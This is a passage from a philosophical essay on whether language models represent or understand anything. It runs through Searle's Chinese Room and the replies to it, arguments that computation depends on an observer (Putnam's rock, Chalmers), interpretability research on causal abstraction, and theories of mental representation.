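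Searle could accept the chess and addition examples and say that understanding is different, since a pocket calculator adds without understanding anything. But he would then need to explain why understanding, unlike the other two, must occur in the operator if it occurs at all.

The most common response to the Chinese Room argument is the systems reply. It grants that the man doesn't understand Chinese, but says he is only one part of a system that also includes the rules, the scratch paper and the store of symbols, and that the whole system might understand. When the argument is applied to a language model, the man does the processor's job, and nobody expected the processor to understand the text by itself.

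Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and the symbols, do all the calculations in his head, and even work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, but he still wouldn't know what any of the Chinese words meant, so the system wouldn't understand them either.

This answer depends on the principle that if a person can't do something, nothing inside the person can do it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a counterexample from the philosopher Jack Copeland. Modules in our brains may solve tensor equations that let us catch a cricket ball, although most of us can't solve such equations. The computer scientist John McCarthy made a similar point in *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (1980), using the two characters who share a body in Robert Louis Stevenson's story. Mr. Hyde is the person who carries out the process in his head, and Dr. Jekyll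 is the process. McCarthy agrees with Searle that Hyde doesn't understand Chinese, but he holds that Jekyll does if Jekyll meets certain other conditions for understanding.

Searle anticipated the reply that one head could contain two subsystems, one for English and one for Chinese, and he thought they were nothing alike. He held that the English subsystem knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only that one squiggle follows another. Applied to a language model, this contrast assumes an answer to the disputed question of whether the model's processing is about anything. Someone who memorised a model's weights and used them to process a Chinese sentence about a hamburger would also track thousands of activations that change with the sentence. The person's ignorance of what these activations are for doesn't settle whether any of them is about hamburgers.

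According to the virtual-mind reply, a running program may create an agent distinct from both the operator and the machine, as a video game creates characters whose knowledge differs from one another's and from the console's. The reply doesn't depend on the claim that the system itself understands. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions ChatGPT as another familiar source of such agents. The philosopher David Cole supports the reply by considering the room's conversations. If someone outside asks in Chinese "How tall are you?" or "What did you have for breakfast?", the reply won't describe Searle's height or breakfast. His memories and opinions play no part in the answers. So if anyone in the room understands Chinese, it isn't Searle, and we should expect him not to understand it whether or not a virtual agent does.

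Roger Penrose thought it very implausible that a disembodied understanding could accompany someone's calculations without affecting that person's own consciousness. The idea does sound strange because it involves a conscious understander, but someone could reject such an understander and still think that some of the numbers on the clerk's paper represent something.

Searle's better complaint is that these replies give no independent reason to believe that anything in the room understands. The only evidence is that the answers are good, and the dispute is about whether good answers are enough. He adds that if suitable inputs, outputs and a program in between were enough for cognition, many systems that clearly don't think would count as thinking. Both complaints are fair, but the clerk's ignorance is still not much evidence about whether the whole system understands.

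### Simulated brains and the Chinese gym

Defenders of the brain-simulator reply say that a program that copied, neuron by neuron, what happens in a Chinese speaker's brain would surely understand Chinese. Searle responded by imagining an operator who opens and closes valves in a huge network of water pipes laid out like the speaker's neurons. He claimed that there would obviously be no understanding there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that his claim no longer rests on the operator's ignorance but on the sense that waterworks can't understand. Leibniz's mill argument relies on the same intuition about machinery.

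The brain simulator reply doesn't directly defend language models, which don't copy brains neuron by neuron, but it shows how much Searle's argument would rule out. If doing a model's arithmetic by hand proves that the model has no meaning, then doing a simulated brain's arithmetic by hand proves the same about the simulation. Searle accepts this because he thinks a simulation reproduces only the formal side of what it simulates, which is why a simulated stomach can't digest a pizza.

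A computer that simulates an adding machine produces actual sums, but one that simulates digestion doesn't digest any food. So we need to know whether meaning is more like digestion or addition. Searle supports his side with the example of thirst, since at least some kinds of thirst depend on the peptide angiotensin II acting on neurons in the hypothalamus. This example favours his view because thirst is a bodily sensation. It isn't obvious that representing Paris as the capital of France also depends on a particular chemical.

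The psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn imagined surgeons replacing someone's neurons one at a time with chips that have the same inputs and outputs. On Searle's view, he wrote, the patient would probably go on talking exactly as before, but would eventually stop meaning anything by it. Searle's view may still be correct, but it is hard to say when the meaning would disappear or what would show that it had.

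Searle addressed neural networks long before large language models existed. He imagined a "Chinese gym", a hall full of English speakers who carry out the operations of the nodes and connections in a network. None of them speaks Chinese, and Searle says the group has no way to learn what any Chinese word means. He argues that using many people instead of one makes no difference, because a serial machine can compute anything a parallel machine can.

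Churchland and Churchland thought that Searle's argument didn't apply to neural networks, because a network transforms one vector into another, whereas Schank's programs manipulated symbols according to rules about their structure. The hand calculation supports Searle, because the clerk follows formal rules throughout and gets the same numbers as a language model's chips, even though she does the multiplications one by one and the chips do many at once. A network is therefore no less formal than a rulebook, though its vectors may turn out to represent things in a way that Schank's symbols didn't.

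Churchland and Churchland's other objections to the gym are stronger. They point out that no neuron in a person's brain understands English, although the whole brain does, so it is irrelevant that nobody in the gym understands Chinese. They also calculate that a gym with one person for each neuron and one for each connection would need at least 10^14 people, the population of more than 10,000 Earths. A small language model with 7 billion weights would need far fewer, but one person per weight would still require most of the people now alive.

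Searle concedes that a large enough gym might have mental features that none of its members has, but he insists that this would have nothing to do with computation. Critics of language models who rely on him therefore can't cite him as ruling out meaning in a large physical system that runs a program. He denies only that the program alone would give the system meaning.

### The luminous room

Churchland and Churchland parodied the whole argument. In 1864 James Clerk Maxwell suggested that light consists of electromagnetic waves. An opponent might have replied that electricity and magnetism are forces, that the essential property of light is luminance, and that forces alone are not sufficient for luminance. To support the last premise, he could describe a man waving a bar magnet up and down in a dark room. By Maxwell's theory this produces electromagnetic waves, but the room stays pitch-black.

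Maxwell would still have been right. The man waves the magnet about 10^15 times too slowly to produce visible light. The opponent's premise seemed obvious but was false, and only research into light could have shown this. Churchland and Churchland think we are as ignorant about meaning as the opponent was about light. They agree with Searle that his room doesn't understand Chinese, but they deny that examining it proves anything about symbol manipulation in general.

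Searle answers that the two cases differ because electromagnetic waves are physical and have effects that physicists could discover, while formal symbols have no physical properties. He therefore sees no need to wait for research on the causal powers of 0s and 1s. If his opponents mean the hardware, it does have causal powers, but strong AI holds that the hardware is irrelevant.

He is right that there is nothing more to find out about the numerals, but there can be a great deal to find out about a long calculation with them, as there was with the modular-addition network. So it may be sensible to wait for research on a trained network, even if it would be silly to wait for research on the number 1.

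### Recipes and cakes

David Chalmers's parody, published in 1996, deals with the difference between a program and the machine that runs it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the steps:

1. Recipes are syntactic.
2. Syntax is not sufficient for crumbliness.
3. Cakes are crumbly.
4. Therefore carrying out a recipe is not sufficient for making a cake.

The conclusion is false, since carrying out a good recipe does make a crumbly cake. The argument wrongly applies what is true of the recipe as text to the recipe in use. A page in a cookbook isn't crumbly and can't make anything crumbly by itself, but a cook who follows it combines flour and butter and bakes them. Dennett made the same point about computers, remarking that a program lying on a shelf can't even add. In a language model, the file of weights on a disk corresponds to the recipe. The file contains no activations, so even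 if it means nothing as text, that doesn't settle whether anything in the running model has meaning.

Searle has a good answer to the parody. The cake is crumbly because of its ingredients, and a cook who followed the same steps with sand and glue would not get a cake. Strong AI, as Searle describes it, is the view that any material will do, including old beer cans wired together and powered by windmills, so long as it runs the right program. Taken this way, the parody supports Searle, because it shows that carrying out formal instructions yields the result only with the right materials, which is what he believes about minds and brains.

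The defender of language models can reply that only some products depend on their material. Crumbliness does, but people can get a correct sum with beads, pencils or chips. In each case, one state causes another in a regular pattern. A program specifies such a pattern, and a machine running it physically has that pattern. The defender can therefore reject both of Searle's options, because the pattern is neither an abstract symbol nor a fact about silicon in particular. Searle grants that symbols in a running machine have one power, the power to cause the next step. He thinks this is far too little for meaning, while many of his opponents think meaning consists of enough of this causation, organised in the right way.

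Jerry Fodor once argued that the room does not run the program at all, because even the man inside it lacks the right pattern of causes. In a computer, one symbol directly causes the next, but in the room a person reads the rule and decides to follow it. Searle called this "perhaps the most desperate" of the criticisms. If Fodor were right, the clerk with her pencil wouldn't be running the language model either, and her case would be no evidence about the model. The drawback of this defence is that it makes meaning depend on whether a person or a wire passes the numbers along. It also conflicts with how people ordinarily describe calculation, since they would say that an accountant who works through a procedure on paper has carried it out.

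The parody therefore removes one argument against language models without providing one in their favour. To decide whether meaning is like crumbliness or like a sum, we would need an account of what makes a state mean something, and neither Searle's premises nor Chalmers's contain one. (Searle later argued that even whether a machine has syntax depends on an observer, and he came to tie meaning closely to consciousness, but neither claim is among the 1990 premises.)

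### Does it matter that models learn their rules?

Language models learn their weights from data, whereas Schank's programmers wrote their rules by hand. Kim (2026) argues in *Understanding Is Not a Scalar* that this difference undermines Searle's argument. He contrasts the Chinese Room with the trolley problem, where the choice between one death and five remains if a self-driving car replaces the trolley. He calls the Chinese Room "implementation-dependent" because we find it persuasive on the basis of a particular picture of how the machine works, in which a man turns the pages of a rulebook.

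According to Kim, the Chinese Room has two features that modern systems lack. First, designers wrote its static rulebook in advance, and the symbols have only the connections the rules state, so the symbols for "mountain" and "river" are no closer to each other than any other pair. In a trained model, related words have systematically related vectors. Second, the man does not know what kind of question he is handling, such as whether it concerns emotions or geography. Kim contrasts this with experiments in which models' reports about themselves depended on their internal activations.

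The contrast is less sharp than this suggests, because a model's weights also stay fixed while the public uses it. In that respect, the model is still a static rulebook. And when Kim describes the man as unaware of the subject, he is describing the operator. The clerk also doesn't know whether she is processing a question about grief or about rivers, though the numbers on her paper would be different. If those differences matter, they matter as features of the whole system, and the systems reply already covers such features.

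Robert Wright, the editor of the newsletter Nonzero, makes a similar case in its article *Yes, AIs ‘understand’ things*. He imagines placing animals on a graph with lethality on one axis and speed on the other. A rattlesnake might be at (8, 3), a scorpion at (5, 2) and a tiger at (10, 10). A language model builds a similar map with thousands of dimensions, where words with similar meanings are close together, and uses it to produce its answers. Searle's rulebooks contained no such map, so Wright says they lacked "semantic intermediation" and declares the classic argument dead.

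The clerk could also calculate with Wright's map. She would find that the first point is about 3.2 units from the second and about 7.3 from the third, and she could use those distances in later steps without learning that the points represented animals. The axes mean lethality and speed to us because Wright labelled them. Without the labels, the map is a set of numerical relations as formal as anything in Searle's rulebook. Wright foresees the objection that such a map relates words only to one another, and answers it by pointing to models that can also identify an apple through a camera. This is a form of the robot reply, which holds that connecting a computer to the world would give its symbols meaning.

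Still, Kim and Wright's point should affect our judgement. Searle describes the rulebook as only matching shapes to shapes, which makes it easy to believe that nothing in the original room means anything. But if a model has an internal map, a defender of the systems reply who says that the whole system represents a tiger can name a pattern of activation that supposedly does so, and others can test the claim. Kim doesn't think that this refutes Searle. He accepts that the formal argument may survive, and says only that it needs independent justification because the old picture can no longer support it.

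Cappelen and Dever are much more dismissive. They contrast some people's reactions to an odd story about a man in a box with billions of real interactions with systems that write, translate, program and answer medical questions. They think the interactions count for infinitely more, and that attention to cases like Searle's has distorted philosophical work on AI for decades.

Cappelen and Dever have a point about Searle's story, since our reactions to it are reactions to something nobody has ever met, and the clerk's 8,400-year conversation is stranger still. But Searle stipulated that the room's answers would be as good as a native speaker's. The people outside could describe their conversations with it in the same terms that Cappelen and Dever use about ChatGPT, so a longer list of things that models do well doesn't answer him. Rejecting the story as evidence removes the main support for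 the premise that syntax isn't sufficient for semantics, but it doesn't show that the premise is false.

Searle's best reply to all three is that he never relied on how a program came about. Writing about neural networks, he said his argument "applies to any computational system", and his premise that programs are formal doesn't depend on who or what wrote them. Training is also a formal procedure. With vastly more time, the clerk could carry out back-propagation by hand, and she would end up with a rulebook she had produced herself and still couldn't interpret. Someone who copied down the finished weights would have the same program.

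This reply also shows the limit of Searle's argument. If a random-number generator happened to produce the exact weights of a trained model, the two programs would be identical, and the clerk would do the same sums with either. But only the trained model's weights would come from millions of sentences that people wrote about hamburgers, rivers and tigers. If that history affects what the activations are about, then Searle is right that the program alone isn't sufficient for meaning, but the trained model might still have meaning.

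## Searle's claim that computation depends on an observer

In the Chinese Room argument, Searle assumed that a computer manipulates symbols and denied only that this is enough for meaning. Ten years later he decided that he had conceded too much. In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, a 1990 lecture to the American Philosophical Association, and in his 1992 book *The Rediscovery of the Mind*, he argued that syntax is, as he put it, not intrinsic to physics, meaning that an object contains symbols or runs a program only relative to someone who treats it that way.

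Searle calls a feature "intrinsic" if a thing has it regardless of what anyone thinks. Leaves carry out photosynthesis and hearts pump blood whether or not anybody is watching. Searle puts computation in the same class as chairs, which depend on people to use them or regard them as chairs. An explorer might find a boulder shaped exactly like a chair, but it wouldn't function as one until somebody sat on it or thought of it as a chair.

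### The wall and the word processor

Searle starts from Turing's definition of a computer as a machine that rewrites 0s and 1s by following instructions. A home computer contains no 0s or 1s, only physical states that people can treat as 0s and 1s. Engineers might choose 4 volts and 7 volts, but water pipes, cogs or trained pigeons would work as well. Searle's opponents saw nothing odd in this, since a carburettor can also be made of different materials, such as brass or steel. He answers that people define carburettors by a physical effect, which rules out making them from pigeons, but define computers only by the assignment of 0s and 1s.

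If a physical system computes only because an observer assigns computational meaning to its states, then almost anything can count as a computer. Searle said that the wall behind him was running WordStar, an early word processor, because some pattern in the movement of its molecules had the same structure as the program. By the same reasoning, a big enough wall would run every program, including any that the brain runs.

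Searle presents the wall, the most famous part of his argument, as a consequence of the deeper point that syntax depends on an observer. He grants that a tighter definition of computation could probably exclude walls, but he thinks syntax would still depend on an observer. Texas A&M University–Corpus Christi's *Searle's Argument* instead reconstructs his reasoning by deriving the conclusion about syntax from the claim that anything can count as a computer.

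### Derived and original intentionality

In philosophy, "intentionality" is the property of being about something. Ink marks on a page have derived intentionality, because they mean something only through the people who use or interpret them. A state has original intentionality if its meaning does not depend on anyone's interpretation. Searle thinks that a person's visual experience of an approaching car has original intentionality and that nothing in a computer does.

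A computer's voltages seem to need interpretation before they represent a number or a letter. Suppose eight points on a memory chip are at low, high, low, low, low, low, high and low voltage. If high counts as 1, they give the binary number 01000010, which is 66 and stands for the letter "B" in a standard text code. If high counts as 0, the same voltages give 10111101, which is 189.

A language model adds more steps of this kind. Engineers read the voltages as digits and the digits as numbers, the tokenizer's table pairs 359 with "un", and users read the resulting text as English. On Searle's view, people supply all of these steps. Like the ink, the numbers in the model would then mean something only to the people who use it.

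### Running a program on a rock

Hilary Putnam reached a similar result more precisely. In an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988), he offered a proof that every ordinary physical object implements every finite-state automaton, which is a machine with a fixed list of states and rules for moving between them. In *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996), Chalmers quotes the proof and explains where it goes wrong.

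Suppose a machine has two states, A and B, and always switches from one to the other. A rock can be described as going through the same sequence over four minutes. The set s1 contains every exact physical condition the rock passes through in the first minute, and s2, s3 and s4 do the same for the later minutes. If we label s1 and s3 "A", and s2 and s4 "B", the rock goes through A, B, A, B, as the machine would. No condition gets both labels, because the rock never returns to exactly the same condition. Putnam argued that radiation from natural clocks guarantees this. The same method works for any machine that takes no input, however many states it has.

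The trouble appears once the machine has an input. Suppose it stays in its current state when it receives 0 and switches when it receives 1. If it starts in A, it is in B whenever it has received an odd number of 1s, so after two inputs it has computed their exclusive or. Let a tap on the rock count as 1 and no tap as 0, and suppose someone taps the rock at the end of each of the first three minutes.

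| Inputs | States of the machine | Labels on the rock |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | A, B, A, B | A, B, A, B |
| 1, 0, 1 | A, B, B, A | A, B, then A or no label |

The top row shows what happened, and the labels fit it. In the bottom row the second tap never comes, so the machine stays in B. If taps make no difference to the rock, it goes into s3 anyway, which is labeled A. If they do make a difference, it goes into some new, unlabeled condition. Someone could label that condition "B" afterwards, but she would first have to work out the machine's next state herself.

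### Chalmers's requirement

Chalmers concludes that a system must do more than go through the right sequence once to implement a machine. Whenever it is in a state that corresponds to A and receives a 1, it must move to a state that corresponds to B, however it reached the first state. The same must hold for every state and input in the machine's table, including those that never come up. Philosophers call claims about what would have happened counterfactuals, so Chalmers is requiring counterfactual-supporting structure. *Computation implementation cognition* summarizes his complaint about Putnam's proof, which is that the rock implements only a single run.

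Chalmers concedes that a rock would satisfy his requirement for implementing any machine without input if it contained a clock and a dial. The clock would reliably go through a series of states. The dial would stay wherever someone set it, and its other settings would supply the states that never came up. He takes this to show that machines without input are too simple to describe a mind.

A loophole remains even when inputs are included. Suppose one device outputs zero whatever number it receives, while a second, the prime tester, works out whether the number is prime and then outputs zero anyway. If the first device has a dial and also keeps a record of all its inputs, its total state is different after every series of inputs. A labeller can then match each total state to the state the prime tester would be in after the same inputs, so the first device passes as a prime tester.

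Chalmers closes most of this gap by treating a state as a list of components, each in its own region of the object. Each component's next value depends on the others according to rules that must hold for every combination of values. A false implementation then has to copy its whole state into every component at every step. With only three components, it would grow by a factor of 3^100, or about 5 × 10^47, in a hundred steps. He admits that this rules out false implementations by their size and that the definition still needs another condition. The definition may also be too strict, since ordinary computers move the same component around in memory.

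Unlike the rock, a computer running a language model responds to changes in its input as the program specifies. If someone changes one word of the prompt, the chips go through the different states that the program specifies for the new prompt. Searle's wall has no keyboard or other input device, and nothing suggests that its molecules would have moved as the program requires for a different keystroke.

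### What Searle could reply

Searle could grant all this and say that Chalmers has only found a pattern of physical events. He accepts that such patterns exist, and even that researchers might find one in his brain that matched a text-editing program. But he denies that finding the pattern amounts to finding a computation, just as finding the boulder doesn't amount to finding a chair. In The New York Review of Books, he made the more cautious claim that nobody had yet given a clear sense to the question of whether brains are intrinsically digital computers.

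A simple electronic component gives Searle a better example than the wall. Its output voltage is high only when both input voltages are high. If high means 1, the output is 1 only when both inputs are 1, so the component computes "and". If high means 0, the output is 0 only when both inputs are 0, so it computes "or". The component would behave the same way in all circumstances under either description, so Chalmers's requirement gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

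This makes the choice of description depend on an observer, and Chalmers accepts that one system can implement several machines. But the observer has little freedom, because one combination of inputs leads to one result and the other three lead to the other, whatever names she uses. Even if she used a different code for each wire, she could not turn the component into one that computes exclusive or, where each result comes from two combinations. A defender of representation who needs only a stable pattern of causes inside the model can rely on that pattern and still accept Searle's use of the word "computation".

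Another reply attacks the counterfactuals. Bishop argues in *Counterfactuals cannot count* that, over a limited period, any object goes through the same series of states as a given machine running on a given input. This is weaker than the claim that every object implements every machine. Someone who thinks the machine is conscious and a rock isn't must then say that transitions which never happened made the difference. In 1989, Maudlin raised a related doubt about whether blocking an unused connection could change what someone is experiencing.

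That is a real difficulty for theories of consciousness, and Chalmers says it needs separate treatment. It is less of a difficulty for theories of representation, because what a state is about plausibly does depend on what would have happened in other circumstances. A pressure gauge whose needle has stuck at 30 doesn't measure the pressure, even when the pressure happens to be 30, because the needle would have pointed to 30 whatever the pressure was.

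Gualtiero Piccinini excludes the rock in a different way. On his mechanistic account, a computing system is a mechanism that has the function of processing its internal states according to a rule that depends only on differences between the states, not on what they are made of. A rock doesn't have that function, whatever sequence of states it goes through, but a chip does. The account does not require the states to mean anything, so a system can compute without representing anything.

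Searle would say that the chip has its function only because people designed it and use it, which is the dependence he meant. This is hard to deny for artefacts. But a water pump also has its function because engineers wanted one, and whether it moves water doesn't depend on how anyone interprets it. Such accounts are still disputed. *Author's Reply to Frances Egan*, a defence of the book *The Idealized Mind* (2025), argues that Egan's account of computation confuses a model with the system it describes, and extends the criticism to Piccinini. Egan denies any confusion.

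### The same problem in interpretability research

Researchers who study the inner workings of neural networks face a practical version of Putnam's problem. To find out whether a network is carrying out a particular algorithm, they must pair the algorithm's variables with parts of the network's activations. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins* (2025) connects Chalmers's account with causal abstraction, the framework that many of these researchers use, and examines which pairings should be allowed.

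In a typical test, researchers run the network on two inputs, then copy the activations that supposedly hold one variable in the first run into the second. They check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts, and the share of correct predictions is called the "interchange-intervention accuracy". Since a single unit rarely holds a whole variable, before copying they use a function called an alignment map to convert the activations to new coordinates.

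Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that this test is uninformative if the alignment map can be arbitrarily complicated, because some map will then match any algorithm for a task to any network that solves the task. The proof also assumes that the possible inputs can be listed, that every layer keeps different inputs distinct and can still lead to every output, and that the network has enough units to line up with the algorithm's steps. Chalmers's record of inputs likewise kept different inputs distinct in the lazy device. If every input leaves its own trace, a sufficiently elaborate labelling can match the traces to the states of any chosen algorithm.

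Sutter and colleagues tested whether such maps can be learned in practice. They trained a small three-layer network to decide whether two pairs of items were alike, meaning that the items matched in both pairs or in neither. With linear maps, which can only rotate or reflect the activations, the expected algorithms fitted the early layers much better than the last one. With flexible non-linear maps, they fitted every layer almost perfectly. The most complex map scored over 80 per cent even on an untrained network with random weights. One algorithm, which simply copied the first item, stayed at around 50 per cent with every map. Sutter and colleagues suspect that even their flexible map was too weak in that case.

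They then tested Pythia, a family of language models, using versions with 31 million to 410 million weights. In one test sentence, Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, and the model has to supply "Juana". The algorithm's one internal variable records the order of the names. Only the two larger models learned the task, yet non-linear maps reached 100 per cent on models of every size while the models' weights were still random. The 410-million-weight model began to solve the task at about training step 3,000, but a non-linear map with eight layers scored nearly perfectly from the start.

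Linear maps gave more sensible results. Their accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's own performance and came close to perfect only when the model was fully trained. When Sutter and colleagues fitted the non-linear map on one set of names and tested it on another, its accuracy was low, so it had not captured a general method for handling names.

Neither restriction fully solves the problem. Sutter and colleagues cite strong evidence that networks store some information non-linearly, which a linear map would miss. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model itself, which suggests that they too can partly learn the task. Researchers can weigh a map's accuracy against its complexity, but nobody has a principled rule for how much complexity to allow.

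Searle could say that this proves his point, since people have to decide which maps to allow. They do, but that decision doesn't determine the result. Once researchers allow only linear maps, the name-order algorithm fits a trained Pythia model better than an untrained one, however they interpret the models.

### Multiplication or voltages?

Searle's argument is also a problem for the claim that a language model is just numbers being multiplied. A chip contains voltages, and "multiplying numbers" is one way of describing what they do. If computation exists only in an observer's description, then so does the multiplication.

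Searle pressed this point against cognitive scientists. Suppose a computer multiplies six by eight through repeated addition, and adds by following simple rules for 0s and 1s. His opponents, he says, readily admit that nothing in the machine really corresponds to multiplication, but insist that it really does manipulate 0s and 1s. He replies that admitting this about multiplication already means admitting it about the 0s and 1s.

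Unlike Searle, the "just weights" critic treats the multiplication as real and only the meaning as something people add. She can't use his second argument to defend that position, because it counts against her first premise, that a language model is only arithmetic.

Someone who makes the "just weights" objection could reject Searle's argument that computation depends on an observer and adopt an account like Chalmers's, on which the machine really does multiply. Syntax would then not depend on an observer, and she could still hold, as Searle did in the Chinese Room argument, that syntax isn't sufficient for meaning. But she could no longer dismiss talk of content just because it interprets the voltages, since her own talk of multiplication interprets them too.

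The objector could also accept Searle's whole claim and say that the machine is just voltages. This is consistent, but her objection is then no longer about weights and matrices, and she still has to say what brains have that voltages lack.

### Lerchner's mapmaker

Lerchner (2026), in *The Abstraction Fallacy*, gives a new version of Searle's view. He works at Google DeepMind, though PPC Land's *Google DeepMind researcher argues AI can never be conscious* (2026) notes that he doesn't claim to speak for the company. He argues that computation requires a "mapmaker", an agent with experiences who sorts continuous physical processes into a finite set of symbols. He concludes that no program could make a machine conscious, but much of his reasoning would apply to meaning too.

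Lerchner distinguishes "discretization", the physical process by which a transistor settles at a stable voltage such as 5 volts, from "alphabetization", which requires someone (a mapmaker) to assign that voltage to a symbol such as "1". A change from 2.0 to 2.1 volts is a physical event that makes no difference to the computation, and he infers from this that the computation depends on the mapmaker's rules and not on the physics.

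This goes too far, because the next transistor in a working chip also responds in the same way to both voltages, which is why engineers can treat them alike. A mapmaker who gave them different symbols would make false predictions about the chip. She can choose the names, as with "and" and "or", but the circuit limits how she can group the voltages.

Lerchner also argues that a logic gate switches because a voltage crosses a threshold, and would switch even if the symbol referred to nothing, just as a soprano's high note would shatter a glass even if her words meant nothing. He thinks people escape the problem because a concept such as "red" is a bodily state formed from experiences of red. In his view, an algorithm that sorts data into clusters without supervision has found only a dense region in a space of numbers. His case against machine concepts therefore assumes that having a concept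 requires experience, which anyone who believes in unconscious representations can reject.

*Computation enables action exploding the simulation fallacy*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, praises much of Lerchner's paper but calls the idea that machines can't be conscious absurd, on the grounds that there is nothing magical about biological brains. Lerchner could agree that brains aren't magical, since he allows that an artificial system might be conscious because of its physical make-up. He denies only that its program could make it conscious.

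### Whose meaning would it be?

Cappelen and Dever respond to the charge that models have only derived meaning as they do to other claims that models lack something essential, by arguing that models either meet the supposed requirement or don't need to. Saying that models don't need original intentionality would not help much with the question of representation, because if all the meaning in a model came from its readers, Krzanowski would be right that the meaning isn't the system's own.

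A more promising reply is that not all of the meaning is derived. Engineers decided that 359 would stand for "un", and readers interpret the output, but nobody assigned a meaning to the activations in between. When Nanda and colleagues looked inside their modular-addition network, they had to find out what the circles were for, and they could have been wrong, unlike someone who decides what her own code words mean.

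A state can come from other people without needing them to give it a meaning now. For example, a child learns the word "Tuesday" from other people, but her later thoughts about Tuesday don't depend on anyone interpreting her brain. A critic might object that the activations get their meaning from the people who wrote the training text, but the same reasoning applies to them.

Searle can still reply that Nanda and colleagues found only a pattern, and that a pattern nobody has interpreted isn't about anything. To answer him, a defender of representation has to say what, other than an interpreter, could make a pattern of activation about one thing rather than another.

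## What makes an internal state a representation

Since about 1980, philosophers have tried to explain how a state could be about something without anyone interpreting it. They look at what causes the state, what the state causes in turn, and how it came to have those effects. They developed these theories for frogs, rats and people, but one can apply them to a neural network as well. In their 2026 survey, Millière and Buckner find broad agreement that a representation must carry information about something and that the system must use that information. Most theories also appeal to functions, to explain how a state can be wrong, and some appeal to a match in structure, like the match between a map and a city. (A few authors reserve the word "representation" for conscious, deliberate thought, which would exclude language models from the start.)

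### Carrying information

A state carries information about something if the two vary together reliably enough that knowing one helps you predict the other. A tree's rings, for example, carry information about its age and about past droughts.

Fred Dretske built a theory of content on this relation in *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981). On his definition, smoke carries the information that there is a fire only if a fire is certain given the smoke. Goldstein and Levinstein note in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) that a state therefore can't carry false information. If representing something were the same as carrying information about it in this sense, no representation could be mistaken. Looser definitions, which require only that the smoke make a fire more probable, avoid this consequence.

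Almost any vector in a language model carries some information about the text that produced it, and so does the list of token numbers before the model processes it. If carrying information were enough to make a state a representation, representations would be nearly everywhere.

### Using the information

The metal strip in an old-fashioned thermostat carries information about the temperature, and the thermostat uses that information. The strip consists of two metals that expand at different rates, so it bends as the room cools and closes a switch that turns on the heating. A forester can tell a tree's age from its rings, but nothing in the tree depends on how many there are.

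In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Dretske gave an account of how a state's content could help to explain its effects. When a soprano sings a word and shatters a glass, the word's meaning doesn't help to explain why the glass broke. Similarly, the metal strip in a thermostat closes the switch when it bends, whatever the bending indicates. But someone connected the strip to the heating because its bending indicates the temperature. An animal that learns has no engineer to make such a connection. An internal state comes to control a movement because the state indicated something that made the movement worthwhile. What the state indicates therefore explains why it has the effects it has.

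Training a language model resembles this kind of learning. Back-propagation strengthens an activation's influence on a prediction when a stronger influence would have made the right token more probable. This is often because the activation varied with something useful for the prediction. It does not settle whether that something could be a feature of the world, and not only of the text.

### How a state can be wrong

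A frog shoots out its tongue at small, dark, moving things. Suppose flies usually cause the internal state that triggers the tongue, but a bee sometimes causes it too. If the state is about whatever causes it, it is about flies or bees, and a frog that snaps at a bee has made no mistake. Any theory that relies on causes alone has this problem.

Ruth Millikan answered this in *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984) by appealing to biological functions. A heart that fails still has the function of pumping blood, because hearts exist today as a result of earlier hearts' pumping. A function needn't be what usually happens. Most sperm never fertilise an egg, though that is their function. The frog's state has the function of guiding the tongue to food, because that is how it helped the frog's ancestors survive, so the state is wrong when a bee causes it.

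Tree rings fail this condition too. A tree that stops growing during a summer drought and then starts again can add two rings in one year, and a forester who counts them will get the wrong age. The mistake is the forester's, since it isn't the function of the rings to record years.

Functions don't always settle exactly what a state is about. Millikan looks at what the frog needs from the state, which suggests that its content is "food". Karen Neander looks at what the frog's visual system responds to, which suggests "small, dark, moving thing". On Neander's account, the state was correct about the bee, even though the outcome was bad for the frog.

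A theory based on history also has a strange consequence. Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and producing, by chance, an exact physical copy of a man. The copy has no evolutionary or personal history, so on Millikan's theory its states have no functions and represent nothing, even though it walks and talks like the man. A model whose weights came from a random-number generator but happened to match those of a trained model would be a similar case. Buckner has proposed a forward-looking theory, on which a state is about whatever the system's own error correction tends to make it a better indicator of. That suits a network in training, but it is harder to apply once developers have fixed the weights.

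### Maps and coat pegs

Some representations seem to depend on relations among many states. On a city map, the distances between dots match the distances between stations. In a structural correspondence like this one, relations among internal states (here, marks on paper) match relations among the things they stand for.

Correspondence alone is too easy to find. Suppose five coat pegs hang at different heights. If we pair the highest peg with the most populous of five cities, and so on down, then "higher than" corresponds exactly to "more populous than". The same pegs correspond equally well to the cities' rainfall or to the ages of five cousins. Even without the heights, there are 120 ways to pair five pegs with five cities, and for each we can define a relation that holds between two pegs just when the first peg's city is more populous than the second's. All 120 correspondences are exact,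 but the pegs don't represent any cities. Putnam used the same freedom to choose labels in his proof about the rock.

In *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018), Nicholas Shea argues that a correspondence between a system's internal states and the world counts as representation only if the system exploits it, so that its success at some task depends on the match. He also requires that something like evolution or learning have stabilised the system's performance of the task. A rat's place cells are a plausible example. Each of these neurons fires in a particular part of a familiar area, and cells for neighbouring parts tend to be active together. If the rat plans a route by activating the cells in sequence, it arrives because the relations among the cells match the relations among the places. Scrambling the relations among the cells would get the rat lost. In research on language models,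 the standard example of an exploited correspondence is Othello-GPT, a network trained on records of Othello games.

### Does calling it a representation explain anything?

William Ramsey thinks that a state can meet conditions like these without being a representation. In *Representation Reconsidered* (2007), he asks anyone who calls a state a representation to explain what it does in the system that makes the description useful. When someone pulls a gun's trigger, the firing pin moves and fires the round. The pin carries information about the trigger, the gun uses the pin, and the pin has a function it can fail to perform. But we can explain how the gun works without saying that the pin represents the trigger. Ramsey argues that many supposed representations in neural networks are relays like the firing pin, though he is more willing to count internal maps and models as representations.

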